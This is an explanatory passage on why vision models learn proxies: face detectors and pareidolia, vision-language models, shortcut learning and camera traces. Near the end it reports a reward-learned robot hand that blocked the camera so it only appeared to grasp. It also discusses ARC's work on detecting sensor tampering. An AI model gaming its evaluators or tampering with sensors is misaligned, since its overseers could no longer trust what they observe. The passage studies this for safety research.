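Training on drawings removes most of the shortfall. Bamman and colleagues retrained RetinaFace on about 45,000 cartoon images from the web, and its AP on the film frames rose to 79%. Adding the WIDER FACE photographs to the cartoons made little difference. The AP of the best detector they tested, RT-DETR, rose from 41% to 83%.

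### False positives that look like nothing

Detectors sometimes find a face where none is depicted and a person would see no resemblance to one. Natsume, Inoue and colleagues (2018) compared these errors with face pareidolia in *Understanding Fake Faces*. They gave a Viola–Jones detector and a neural network 1,313 pictures of face-like objects, 1,313 pictures without faces and 50,000 photographs of celebrities, and recorded how often each detector found a face.

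| Pictures | Viola–Jones | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Face-like objects | 1.06% | 7.09% |
| No faces | 0.84% | 1.83% |

Viola–Jones responded to about 14 of the face-like objects and 11 of the other pictures, a difference that chance could easily produce. The network responded to about 93 of the face-like objects and 24 of the other pictures. Natsume and colleagues conclude that existing methods detect no similarity between face-like objects and real faces. Their figures support this for Viola–Jones but not for the network, which was almost four times as likely to respond to a face-like object as to one of the other pictures.

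The researchers also collected false positives by running both detectors on photographs of objects and places. They used a separate program to label what each pixel belonged to, and kept only the detections with no pixels labelled as part of a human. This left 26,006 errors by Viola–Jones and 77,885 by the network. Most look nothing like a face to a person. Some may be portraits on walls, which the labelling program could have classified as pictures rather than people.

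Natsume and colleagues then trained a new classifier to separate the collected errors from ordinary patches of objects, without showing it any real faces. It recognized 99.7% of real faces after training on the Viola–Jones errors and 99.9% after training on the network's errors. The positive training examples were patches that a detector had accepted, and the negative examples were patches in which the detectors had found no face. The classifier could therefore learn the detector's criterion, which real faces also meet. After training on face-like objects, with far fewer examples, it recognized 83% of real faces.

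Detectors thus accept some images that are not faces, and people cannot always tell by looking which ones. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) reports an extreme case, in which researchers built images that Viola–Jones accepts as faces but no person would. The result holds for digital images fed directly into the program, without a camera.

### Sockets, clouds and teapots

Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) built the largest collection of face-like objects for *Seeing Faces in Things*. They searched billions of captioned web images with phrases such as "accidental faces", removed pictures containing real people or animals, and kept 5,000. One annotator drew a box around each illusory face and answered questions about it, such as whether it looked human and how hard it was to spot.

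Hamilton and colleagues report that the annotator judged 69% of the faces easy to spot and 14% hard, and thought 53% were intentional. A teapot shaped to look like a face arguably depicts one, so about half of the collection lies on the border between drawings and accidental resemblances.

Hamilton and colleagues tested two versions of RetinaFace, one built on MobileNet, a small network for phones, and one built on the larger ResNet50. They then fine-tuned both by continuing the training with new examples, and tested them again. The table gives the AP on face-like objects that the detectors had not seen in training.

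| Examples used for fine-tuning | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Face-like objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and face-like objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Fine-tuning the detector on more human faces, as a control for the effect of extra training, hardly changed the result. Blurring the training photographs or adding noise to them helped only a little. Fine-tuning on animal faces raised average precision considerably, although the test pictures contained no real animals. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that human pareidolia may likewise come partly from a need to spot animals, which vary far more in shape and colour than human faces.

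They say that training on animal faces closes about half the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on face-like objects. That is right for ResNet50, where the AP rose by 11.8 points of a 23.5-point gap, but for MobileNet it rose by only 6.9 points of a 24.1-point gap, or 29%. The experiment shows that training on animals can produce such responses in a network, but not whether human vision developed in the same way.

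### Why 8% and 1% can describe similar behaviour

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used the same collection and found a much lower rate. They cut out one face-like region per picture and ran a version of RetinaFace on each. It detected a face in 51 of 4,522 regions, or 1.1%.

This is an acceptance rate, the share of regions the detector accepts at one fixed threshold. AP has no fixed threshold and depends on how the detector ranks all its boxes by score, including those that score far too low to be accepted in normal use. Suppose 100 pictures each contain one face-like object. A detector gives one of these objects a score of 0.6 and nine others scores between 0.1 and 0.4, and it draws no other boxes. With a threshold of 0.5, its acceptance rate is 1%. Its AP is 10%, because precision is 100% at each of the ten objects it found and counts as zero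 for the other 90.

AP also falls when the detector draws boxes in the wrong places. Ten boxes on bare wall with scores above 0.6 would lower the AP to about 3% but leave the acceptance rate at 1%, because that rate covers only the face-like regions. Chen and colleagues also used a different version of RetinaFace and gave it cropped regions instead of whole pictures. The 7.9% therefore can't be converted into the 1.1% or said to contradict it.

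RetinaFace accepted few regions, but it was more likely to accept those that the annotator had described as human-like (2.5%, compared with 0.7% of the rest) and those where the face was easy to spot (1.5%, compared with 0.2% where it was hard). YOLOv8, a general object detector, reported a person in 8.6% of regions. But in a subset of 400 pictures, it reported a person about as often in a piece of background (6.5%) as in the face-like region (6.25%), so the resemblance to a face had no visible effect.

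At its normal threshold, a modern face detector seldom responds to face-like objects such as sockets and clouds, but a clear photograph of a face meets the criterion it has learned. Posters and screens are therefore the more likely source of false positives for a developer who needs to know whether a living person is present. A low false-positive rate across many objects is less reassuring for a fixed camera, because if one of the rare objects that pass the threshold is in view, the detector may respond to it all day.

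### How far people and networks agree

People differ in which objects they see as faces, and an object has no definite property of looking like a face. Villani and Maiello (2026), in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, showed seven people 75 pictures from Hamilton and colleagues' collection, 25 for each level of difficulty, and 25 control pictures. As the difficulty increased, the participants detected fewer faces, took longer and gave lower ratings of "faciness". A single annotator had assigned the difficulty levels, so these results are useful evidence that the levels also apply to other people.

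Different participants' ratings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.70, but some people consistently gave higher ratings than others. Like the participants' ratings, the confidence of two RetinaFace versions fine-tuned on face-like objects fell from easy to hard pictures. The study had only seven participants, and because the detectors were fine-tuned, the result does not describe detectors as they are sold. Still, disagreement among people limits the score a detector could achieve on such a test. If a second annotator would have boxed different objects, even an ideal detector could not reach an AP of 100%.

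A network's training can also affect why it responds to a face-like object. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained five networks of the same design on different tasks. One learned both to tell individual people apart and to sort objects into categories. The other four learned only one of these tasks or a simplified combination, such as sorting objects with all faces in a single category. Gupta and Dobs then tested the networks on 32 real faces, 32 face-like objects and 32 similar objects that did not look like faces.

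Gupta and Dobs covered small areas of each picture, measured how the network's answer changed, and scored each part from 0 to 1 for how much it mattered. When the network with both full tasks classified a face-like object as a face, the "eyes" scored 0.72 and the "mouth" 0.67. In the other four networks, the "eyes" scored between 0.42 and 0.52, which was about the same as or lower than when the network classified the picture as an object. Three of these four did rely on the "mouth". People are thought to depend mainly on the eyes, so only the network with both tasks resembled them in this respect.

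Gupta and Dobs also compared the networks with recordings of brain activity from 22 people. About 165 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the brain's response to face-like objects was most similar to its response to real faces. By 255 milliseconds it was much closer to the response to ordinary objects. The correlations behind this result are weak (0.08 and 0.20), but the pattern fits the everyday experience of seeing a face in a socket and knowing at once that it is a socket. A detector with a single face score has no later stage to correct a mistaken first response.

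### Which textures look like faces

Hamilton and colleagues also proposed a mathematical model of when a random texture looks like a face. The model builds a texture by adding up fixed patterns, from broad patches of light and dark to fine ripples. The strength of pattern i is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_i. The face in question contains the same pattern with strength a_i, and the observer tolerates a deviation of about γ_i. The likelihood that pattern i matches is then

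P_i = 1/√(2π(σ_i² + γ_i²)) · exp( −a_i² / (2(σ_i² + γ_i²)) )

For a given a_i, this is largest when σ_i² + γ_i² equals a_i², so the texture should vary about as strongly as the face does. The likelihood for the whole face is the product over all patterns.

This example uses invented numbers, with γ set to 1 for every pattern. For each pattern, σ² is 3 if the texture contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Including a pattern then multiplies the likelihood of a match by ½ · exp(0.375a²).

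| Patterns included | Strength of the last one in the face (a) | Likelihood multiplied by | Total, compared with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the broadest) | 4 | 202 | 202 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2.24 | 452 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.33 | 0.97 | 440 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 320 |

A face has strong broad patterns, which a blank image lacks. The fine patterns in a face are weak, so a texture that contains them at full strength usually adds detail that doesn't belong in a face. The likelihood therefore peaks at medium complexity, here with two patterns.

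A second model replaces the patterns with recognizable parts. It requires exactly one correct part in each of four places (two eyes, a nose and a mouth) and no part of the wrong kind. If parts are scattered at random, with an average of λ parts of each kind per place, the probability is

P = λ⁴ · e^(−16λ)

This probability is highest, at about 7 in 100,000, when λ = 1/4 and each place contains an average of one part of any kind. With fewer parts the face is more likely to be incomplete, and with more it is more likely to have extra parts in it.

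To test the prediction, the researchers showed 14 people random textures at nine levels of complexity and asked how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. The number peaked at a medium level. The fine-tuned detectors also peaked at medium complexity on 5,000 such textures, as did Viola–Jones. The participants had been told to count anything that felt like a face and that no answer was wrong, so the absolute numbers mean little. The peak is better established, but it doesn't show which model is right, because both predict it. If it also occurs in real scenes, plain walls and dense gravel should cause fewer such errors than stains, bark or patchy shadow.

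### Scrambled faces and plain colour

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, behave very differently from face detectors on the same pictures. Chen and colleagues asked six models to sort face-like regions into five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Three were vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM). Two were versions of CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and they chose the category that matched best. The sixth was a Vision Transformer, which received no text and assigned each region to the category whose examples it resembled most.

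Of the 4,522 regions, 3,408 had a label other than human-like. LLaVA-1.5 classified 56% of these as human, Qwen2-VL 51% and the larger CLIP model 45%. The smaller CLIP model did so for 15%, and SmolVLM and the Vision Transformer for about 5% each. Chen and colleagues contrast these answers with how people see the same faces, but one annotator assigned all the labels, and others might have seen more of the faces as human.

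A high rate of "human" answers is not enough to identify what the model responded to. A standard check among neuroscientists who study face perception is to compare the response to an intact face with the response to a scrambled one, which has the same colours and textures in the wrong arrangement. If the two responses are the same, the arrangement did not cause them.

Chen and colleagues applied this check to 400 of the regions that the annotator had not read as human. They made three controls for each. The scrambled control cuts the region into 64 tiles and shuffles them. The background control is a piece of the same photograph away from any illusory face. The mean-colour control is a plain patch in the region's average colour. The measure is a simple difference,

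Δ = (share of regions called human) − (share of controls called human)

and a positive value means that the model favours the face-like arrangement. The table gives the shares for a question that described each category as a kind of face, such as "a human face", and "other" as "none of the above". The last column gives the answers for photographs of real faces, where Chen and colleagues tested them.

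| Model | Face-like region | Background | Scrambled | Plain colour | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| CLIP, smaller | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% | 71% |
| CLIP, larger | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% | – |
| Vision Transformer | 5% | 9% | 9% | 1% | – |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar values in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5 responded to the arrangement, with a Δ of 34 points for scrambled regions. Qwen2-VL answered "human" about as often for background as for face-like regions, and it gave that answer for every plain patch. "Human" was its default answer when there was nothing to see. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person in all 20, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description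 when they sent the question with no image.

The smaller CLIP model labelled scrambled regions human more often than it did photographs of real people. CLIP has no threshold and must return one of the five categories. Hardly any image matches the phrase "none of the above", so the model assigned scrambled regions to the kind of face they matched best, even when the match was poor. Chen and colleagues checked that the edges of the tiles were not responsible. Both CLIP models labelled about 84% of strongly blurred regions human, although these have no such edges.

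### How the wording changes the answer

The wording of the categories changed these results for the same images. When the question listed only the five names, LLaVA-1.5 classified 11% of the face-like regions and 17% of the backgrounds as human. Describing each name as a kind of face raised the figure for face-like regions to the 59% in the table and produced a clear preference for the face-like arrangement. A third version added that the crop might contain "a face-like pattern" and widened the human category to include human-like patterns. LLaVA-1.5 then classified 96% of the face-like regions as human, but also every scrambled region and every plain patch, so its preference disappeared.

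Qwen2-VL's default also changed with the wording. It labelled none of the plain patches human when given bare names and all of them when given descriptions. SmolVLM labelled 4 to 6% of the face-like regions human under all three wordings, always a higher rate than for the controls. Both models have roughly two billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference between them.

CLIP began to favour intact regions over scrambled ones once Chen and colleagues gave it better descriptions. They wrote four texts per category, and those for "other" named something an image could match, such as "household objects without a face". With these texts, the smaller model labelled 36% of intact regions human, 22% of scrambled ones and no plain patches. But the larger model still labelled 58% of regions human when they were scrambled by another method, which keeps the overall mix of coarse and fine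 detail while destroying every shape.

Chen and colleagues think that the models learned the word "face" from captions, where it nearly always refers to a person's face. In CLIP's internal comparison of texts, "a face" is indeed closer to "a human face" than to "an animal face" or "a cartoon face". This would explain why LLaVA-1.5 called 45% of the faces labelled as animals human, but not the results for the plain patches, which contain no face.

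A forced choice among five categories also exaggerates some of these errors, because the answer "human" may only indicate that the pattern looks more like a human face than like the alternatives. But Qwen2-VL's free descriptions show that the forced choice doesn't fully explain its errors. All six models are openly available and small enough that the researchers ran them on a laptop; the largest has about seven billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Qwen2-VL from 2024. Larger current models may do much better, and anyone with access to one can run the test, because it needs only the model's answers.

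## Why training settles on correlates

Face detectors respond to sharp posters because their training labels do not distinguish printed faces from living ones. Other systems have the same problem. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, and a rule based on a correlate can match them as well as, or better than, one based on the target property.

### Rules that training cannot tell apart

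Suppose a developer has n training pictures, where x_i is the i-th picture and y_i is its label. The training error of a rule f is the share of pictures it gets wrong:

error(f) = (number of i for which f(x_i) ≠ y_i) / n

This formula depends only on the pictures x_1 to x_n, so two rules that give the same answers on those pictures have the same training error, however much they differ on other pictures.

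For example, suppose a detector can check whether a picture contains the pattern of a face and whether it shows signs of a solid head, such as a shadow on the wall behind. The training pictures show either people facing the camera or empty rooms, so four rules fit the labels perfectly.

| Answer yes if the picture has | Person facing the camera | Empty room | Poster | Person facing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
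| A face pattern | yes | no | yes | no |
| A solid head | yes | no | no | yes |
| Both | yes | no | no | no |
| Either | yes | no | yes | yes |

The developer wants the second rule, but neither a million more pictures of the first two kinds nor a test on pictures held back from the same collection would rule out any of the four. Researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that several rules fit the data and meet the training goal equally well. A real network works with millions of pixel values instead of two facts, so far more rules fit.

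Which correlate a model learns depends partly on the model. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models to control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In training, each of the two tasks always came with its own camera viewpoint, so a model could identify the task from either the instruction or the viewpoint. They then combined the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other and recorded which bowl the gripper moved toward.

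SmolVLA, a small model, never followed the misleading viewpoint. When the researchers replaced its vision-language component with different ones, the new versions generally did worse, and one followed the viewpoint more than any other model tested. Neither the component's size nor its general benchmark scores predicted the outcome. A robot that ignored the viewpoint could still fail to pick up the right bowl.

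### When the proxy has the lower error

Usually no available rule is perfect, and training may then favour the proxy over the target property. Suppose the proxy matches the label in 98% of training cases, so a rule based on it errs on 2%. Another rule estimates the target property from noisy evidence, such as a blurred image, and errs on 5%. Training selects the proxy rule because it makes fewer errors. If the proxy matches the label in only 60% of cases where the detector is used, and the images are no blurrier than before, the proxy rule errs on 40% and the other rule still errs on 5%.

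A rule that follows the proxy in this way is a *shortcut*. It works on the training data because of a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. The change from 98% to 60% is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use.

Giving the model both cues does not solve the problem. If both labels are equally common and the two cues err independently, the best way to combine them is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. In training, the proxy is right 98% of the time and gets a weight of ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, while the noisy evidence is right 95% of the time and gets ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Because the proxy has the larger weight, the best combined rule for the training data follows it whenever the two disagree, which gives the same answers as using the proxy alone. After the shift, the proxy is right only 60% of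 the time and its weight should be ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4, but a model that has finished training keeps the old weight.

Adding a few cases from the new conditions to the test may not expose the shortcut. If they make up a share s of the test, the proxy's error is 2% + 38% × s, which stays below the other rule's 5% until s reaches about 8%.

### Why simple features come first

Even when two features predict the label equally well, training tends to rely more on the one that is easier to use. The usual method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss. Suppose a watermark and the outline of an animal both indicate the right label in every training picture, but the watermark gives a signal of strength 3 and the outline, which is harder to extract, a signal of strength 1. The score for the right label is

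m = 3w_1 + w_2

with both weights starting at zero. Each step changes w_1 three times as much as w_2. The watermark's contribution, 3w_1, is therefore always nine times the outline's. On a new picture where the two conflict, the watermark wins.

The outline's weight is also unlikely to catch up with the watermark's later in training. With the common loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), the size of each step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 once m reaches 5. By then the model classifies most training pictures correctly using the watermark, and the remaining errors are too small to change the outline's weight much.

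Real features differ in complexity as well as in strength. A network can detect a patch of colour in its first layer, but it needs many layers to recognize a shape. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which networks relied on a simple feature even though a more complex one was more informative. Training can therefore settle on a shortcut even when using the more complex feature would give a lower training error.

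### Textures, backgrounds and watermarks

Two early studies made such shortcuts widely known. Sara Beery and colleagues (2018) found that networks were much worse at recognizing animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras when the camera's location was not in the training data. A cow on a beach was a typical failure, because cows in training photographs usually stand on grass. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified these pictures by outline, while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified them by texture. Training on pictures with altered textures made the networks rely more on shape.

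Researchers have since found many more cases. Stojnić and colleagues list graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars in ImageNet and watermarks as one for cardboard boxes in LAION, a collection of captioned web images. Networks also use a zebra's regular stripes as a shortcut, since the stripes stand out when an image is broken down into wave patterns. A model may apply a label to a picture that contains only the shortcut, so it could label a graffitied wall as a freight car.

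A person can notice all of these correlates by looking through enough training pictures, but the ones Stojnić and colleagues later studied are much harder to spot.

### Traces of the camera

Every camera and image program leaves slight marks in the pixel values, for example through its lens, noise reduction or JPEG compression. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether these marks survive in the lists of numbers that image encoders produce from pictures. For each of 47 encoders, they trained a simple classifier on the output to predict how a picture had been taken or processed.

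The content of a picture can also reveal the camera, since people may photograph birds with one kind of lens and food with another. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognize objects. They also used different photographers for the training and test sets. Guessing among the nine camera makers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on images with captions, and more than 30% for some.

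The traces affect which pictures an encoder treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then gave encoders one photograph and had them search for the other photograph of the same object or scene. The search was harder when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. At least one encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

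For example, suppose two pictures gain 0.10 in similarity if they show the same object and 0.04 if they come from the same type of camera. The correct match, taken with a different type of camera, scores 0.10. A picture of a different but similar-looking object, taken with the same type of camera, may score 0.07 for appearance and 0.04 for the camera, so its total of 0.11 ranks it first.

Such effects were large only when the processing of the pictures was correlated with their content. When Ramos and colleagues assigned JPEG settings and other processing at random, the encoders usually classified objects only slightly less accurately than when all pictures were processed the same way.

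### Why encoders learn these traces

Stojnić and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to correlations in the training data, which they measured with Cramér's V, a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The association between an image's JPEG settings and its category was 0.047 in the common 1,000-category version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Both values are low, but models trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to traces.

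The two collections also differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then recompressed every training image, either with its category's setting or with a random one, and varied the share of images that got their category's setting. Even at 100%, an image's setting only narrows its category to about 45 candidates, because that many categories share each setting.

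That was enough to change what the network learned. As the correlation grew, JPEG settings became easier to predict from the network's output. Resizing, camera maker and lens aperture also became easier to predict, although the researchers had not manipulated them. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images. A developer who tested only on the second set would have concluded that the model had improved.

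The correlations also occur without manipulation. About 40 million images in a version of LAION come with camera data, and their captions fall into 6,238 topics. Football photographs, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million images with weaker, normal and stronger links between topic and camera data, and trained the same network on each. The stronger the link, the more the camera type interfered with the search for matching objects. The results for predicting the camera data were less clear.

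Sensitivity to such traces is a fault only for some target properties. The networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better than the ordinary network at telling generated images from photographs, where low-level marks are good evidence.

### Where in a network a shortcut arises

If a single layer contained a shortcut, a developer might be able to retrain only that layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) tested whether shortcuts are localized in this way, using pairs of training sets that differed only in one correlation. In one pair, small photographs of objects had a handwritten digit blended into the corner. The clean version used random digits. In the skewed version, all but about one in 128 images had the digit assigned to their category, such as 3 for cats.

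The researchers divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and the others on skewed data. They trained the blocks at the same time so that each could adapt to its neighbours. The table gives the error on clean test images for ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The two middle values are calculated from the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Trained on clean data | Trained on skewed data | Test error |
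|---|---|---|
| All blocks | None | 4.3% |
| Blocks 1 to 4 | Blocks 5 and 6 | about 7.5% |
| Block 6 | Blocks 1 to 5 | about 9.3% |
| None | All blocks | 25.3% |

Training the early blocks on clean data prevented most of the extra error, even though the later blocks were trained on skewed data. Training only the last block on clean data also removed about three quarters of the extra error, so the earlier blocks must still have carried much of the information about the object. The last block of the fully skewed network hardly used that information. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as two processes, in which earlier blocks pick up the misleading feature and later blocks lose the useful ones.

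No single block of the network accounted for all of the shortcut learning in any of the main experiments, and the location of that learning varied with the shortcut. Networks learned the digit shortcut in fairly early blocks. In a set of portraits where hair colour correlated with gender, about 60% of the shortcut learning took place in the fifth block. A repair aimed at one layer may therefore work for one shortcut but not another.

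### Equally accurate models that measure different things

A developer who cannot find the shortcut inside a model can compare several models. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) proposes this for models whose outputs serve as measurements, such as a temperature calculated from other sensors, and calls these models *learned measurement functions*. Training determines how such a model converts sensor readings into degrees, whereas an engineer designs an ordinary thermometer around a known physical effect.

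Her criterion is *measurement stability*. Let M be the set of all models that the same training procedure could reasonably have produced, for example with new data, another random start or a different set of sensors. The measurement is stable if

m_1(o, c) ≈ m_2(o, c)

for any two models m_1 and m_2 in M, any observation o, and any circumstances c in which the quantity itself keeps its meaning. The sign ≈ allows for differences of scale, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit. Stability is a property of the whole set of models, so no test of a single model can establish it.

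Two instruments can be equally accurate and still fail this criterion. Suppose one thermometer reads 0.3 degrees too high in cold weather and 0.3 too low in hot weather, and another does the reverse. Both have a mean squared error of 0.09, but their readings differ by 0.6 degrees in both cold and hot weather. The difference changes sign between the two, so averaging it over the year would hide it.

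Žliobaitė found a real example in records from an air-quality station. She trained two linear models to estimate temperature. Both received absolute and relative humidity, and each also received signals from two chemical gas sensors that the other lacked. She trained them on the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The models had similar errors, similarly good uncertainty estimates and similar responses to added noise. However, the difference between their temperature estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

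She reaches the strict verdict that neither output counts as a measurement of temperature, although both may be useful predictions. In her plots the models differ by less than half a degree, while the largest mean squared error, about 2, corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 degrees. Most of the error must therefore be common to both models, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

The models probably agree so well because they share humidity inputs, and they might have diverged much more without them. Absolute humidity is the amount of water in the air. Relative humidity is that amount as a share of the most the air can hold, which depends on temperature, so the two measures together determine the temperature. For example, air with 10 grams of water per cubic metre at 50% relative humidity could hold 20 grams, so it must be at about 22 degrees.

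Comparing models is still useful because it needs no labels. If two detectors trained in the same way disagree about a new camera's pictures, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, as Žliobaitė also points out. For example, two face detectors trained on the same labels may both mistake every poster of a face for a real face.

### Agents that learn from a camera image

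So far the model has only judged pictures. The problem gets worse when a second system learns to produce whatever the model approves of. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced a method of this kind in 2017. A person watches two short clips of an agent, a program that acts in a simulated world, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people pick. If it gives two clips total scores of R_1 and R_2, the method treats the probability that a person prefers the first as

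P = e^(R_1) / (e^(R_1) + e^(R_2))

If two samples of the agent's behaviour have predicted scores of 3 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the first is 88%. Training adjusts the predictor to fit the choices people made, and the agent learns to maximize the predicted score. According to DeepMind (2017), a person has to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The target property was a successful grasp, and the proxy was a picture in which the hand covered the object. The people who judged the clips saw only that picture. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

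An agent can turn a rare error into a common one because it searches for high scores. Suppose that out of a million possible movements, ten grasp the object and 200 only look like a grasp. An observer who watches random movements will be fooled by one in 5,000, on average. But if the agent learns one of the 210 movements that look right, and each is equally likely, the chance that it grasps the object is under 5%. An observer's accuracy on random movements is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on the movements an agent selects.

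### Can two causes of one reading be told apart?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has studied a general version of this problem. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show. The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. ARC's idea is that the model's internal calculations may differ between the two cases, in which case a program that inspects them could raise an alarm.

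This only works if the difference can be found with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* shows why that is uncertain with an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a smaller number a and dividing a^n by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. With a = 2, 7 passes because 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, while 6 fails because 2^6 = 64 leaves a remainder of 4.

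A few numbers that are not prime pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a factor of 561. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven of these exceptions, so a number in that range that passes is almost always prime. But a search of the same range for a number above 3 that passes for every a and is also divisible by 3 will find only 561, because the extra condition excludes all primes. In the same way, an agent's search for an easy way to get a high score may exclude all real grasps.

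Better tests than the Fermat test can show that 561 is not prime. The number 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 would be 1 and 560. People found this type of test by studying numbers, and ARC knows of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. Training might likewise produce a model that predicts camera images without producing a way to tell real scenes from faked ones.

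ARC had no example of two clearly different causes that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Even so, the post gives only about a 20% chance that such causes can always be told apart efficiently, in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. One alternative it considers is installing so many well-protected sensors that faking all their readings is harder than doing the task. A sufficiently capable system might still alter the stored records. ARC has since concentrated on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

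### The objection that all perception uses cues

One could object that none of this is special to machines, because people also infer what is in front of them from light and can be wrong. Metamers look identical to people despite having different spectra, and an electrical socket can look like a face. In the robot experiment, it was people who mistook the position of the hand for a grasp.

The objection is correct, so using a proxy cannot be a fault in itself. Žliobaitė makes the same point about ordinary thermometers. Some measure the expansion of a liquid, and others measure electrical resistance or infrared radiation, none of which is temperature. People accept them all as thermometers because, after calibration, they agree with each other wherever temperature matters. A proxy is acceptable if the link between cue and property holds in the conditions of use.

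People can also check a cue in ways that a detector with one fixed camera cannot. Someone unsure about a poster can step to the side, touch it or speak to it. If three cues are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. But if all three come from the same picture, a good print may make them all wrong at once. A person judging from a single photograph loses most of this advantage, as the robot experiment showed.

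Developers can predict some errors more easily than others. A developer can guess that a model will have trouble detecting faces in a dark corridor, because people also struggle to see them there. Few would guess that changing the JPEG settings could affect which object a model recognizes.

### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is training data in which the proxy and the target property don't always occur together. *Counterfactual data* are examples that change the proxy but keep the label, such as the same bird in front of a different background. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments allow an estimate of how much this helps. They pasted land birds and water birds onto pictures of land or water, and varied how many training images had a randomly chosen background. In the rest, the background matched the bird's habitat. The table gives the error on test images with random backgrounds.

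| Network | 1 in 128 random | 1 in 16 random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.9% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| DeiT-Ti | 19.9% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 18.2% | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| VGG-11 | 25.3% | 10.7% | 2.5% |

Raising the share of random backgrounds from under 1% to about 6% cut the error by more than half in every network. About half of those backgrounds matched the bird by chance, so even fewer images contradicted the shortcut. The number of training images stayed the same, so the gain came from variety alone. Gerigk and colleagues likewise argue that more data help robots only if they add the relevant variation. Conditions in the bird experiment were unusually favourable, though, because the researchers knew the shortcut and could swap the backgrounds at will.

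In *worst-group training*, the developer keeps the same data but sorts the examples into groups and minimizes the largest group error instead of the average error. In the earlier example, the proxy matches the label in 98% of training cases. A rule that follows the proxy has an error of 0% in those cases and 100% in the other 2%, while the rule based on noisy evidence has an error of 5% in both groups. The proxy rule has the lower average error, 2% against 5%, but worst-group training favours the evidence rule because its largest group error is 5% rather than 100%.

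Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that this method raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and a language task. They had to combine it with strong limits on how closely the network could fit the training data. Without those limits, a large network can memorize the few exceptions, which brings the training error to zero in every group and leaves the method nothing to correct. The method also needs a label for each example's group, so someone has to suspect the shortcut first.

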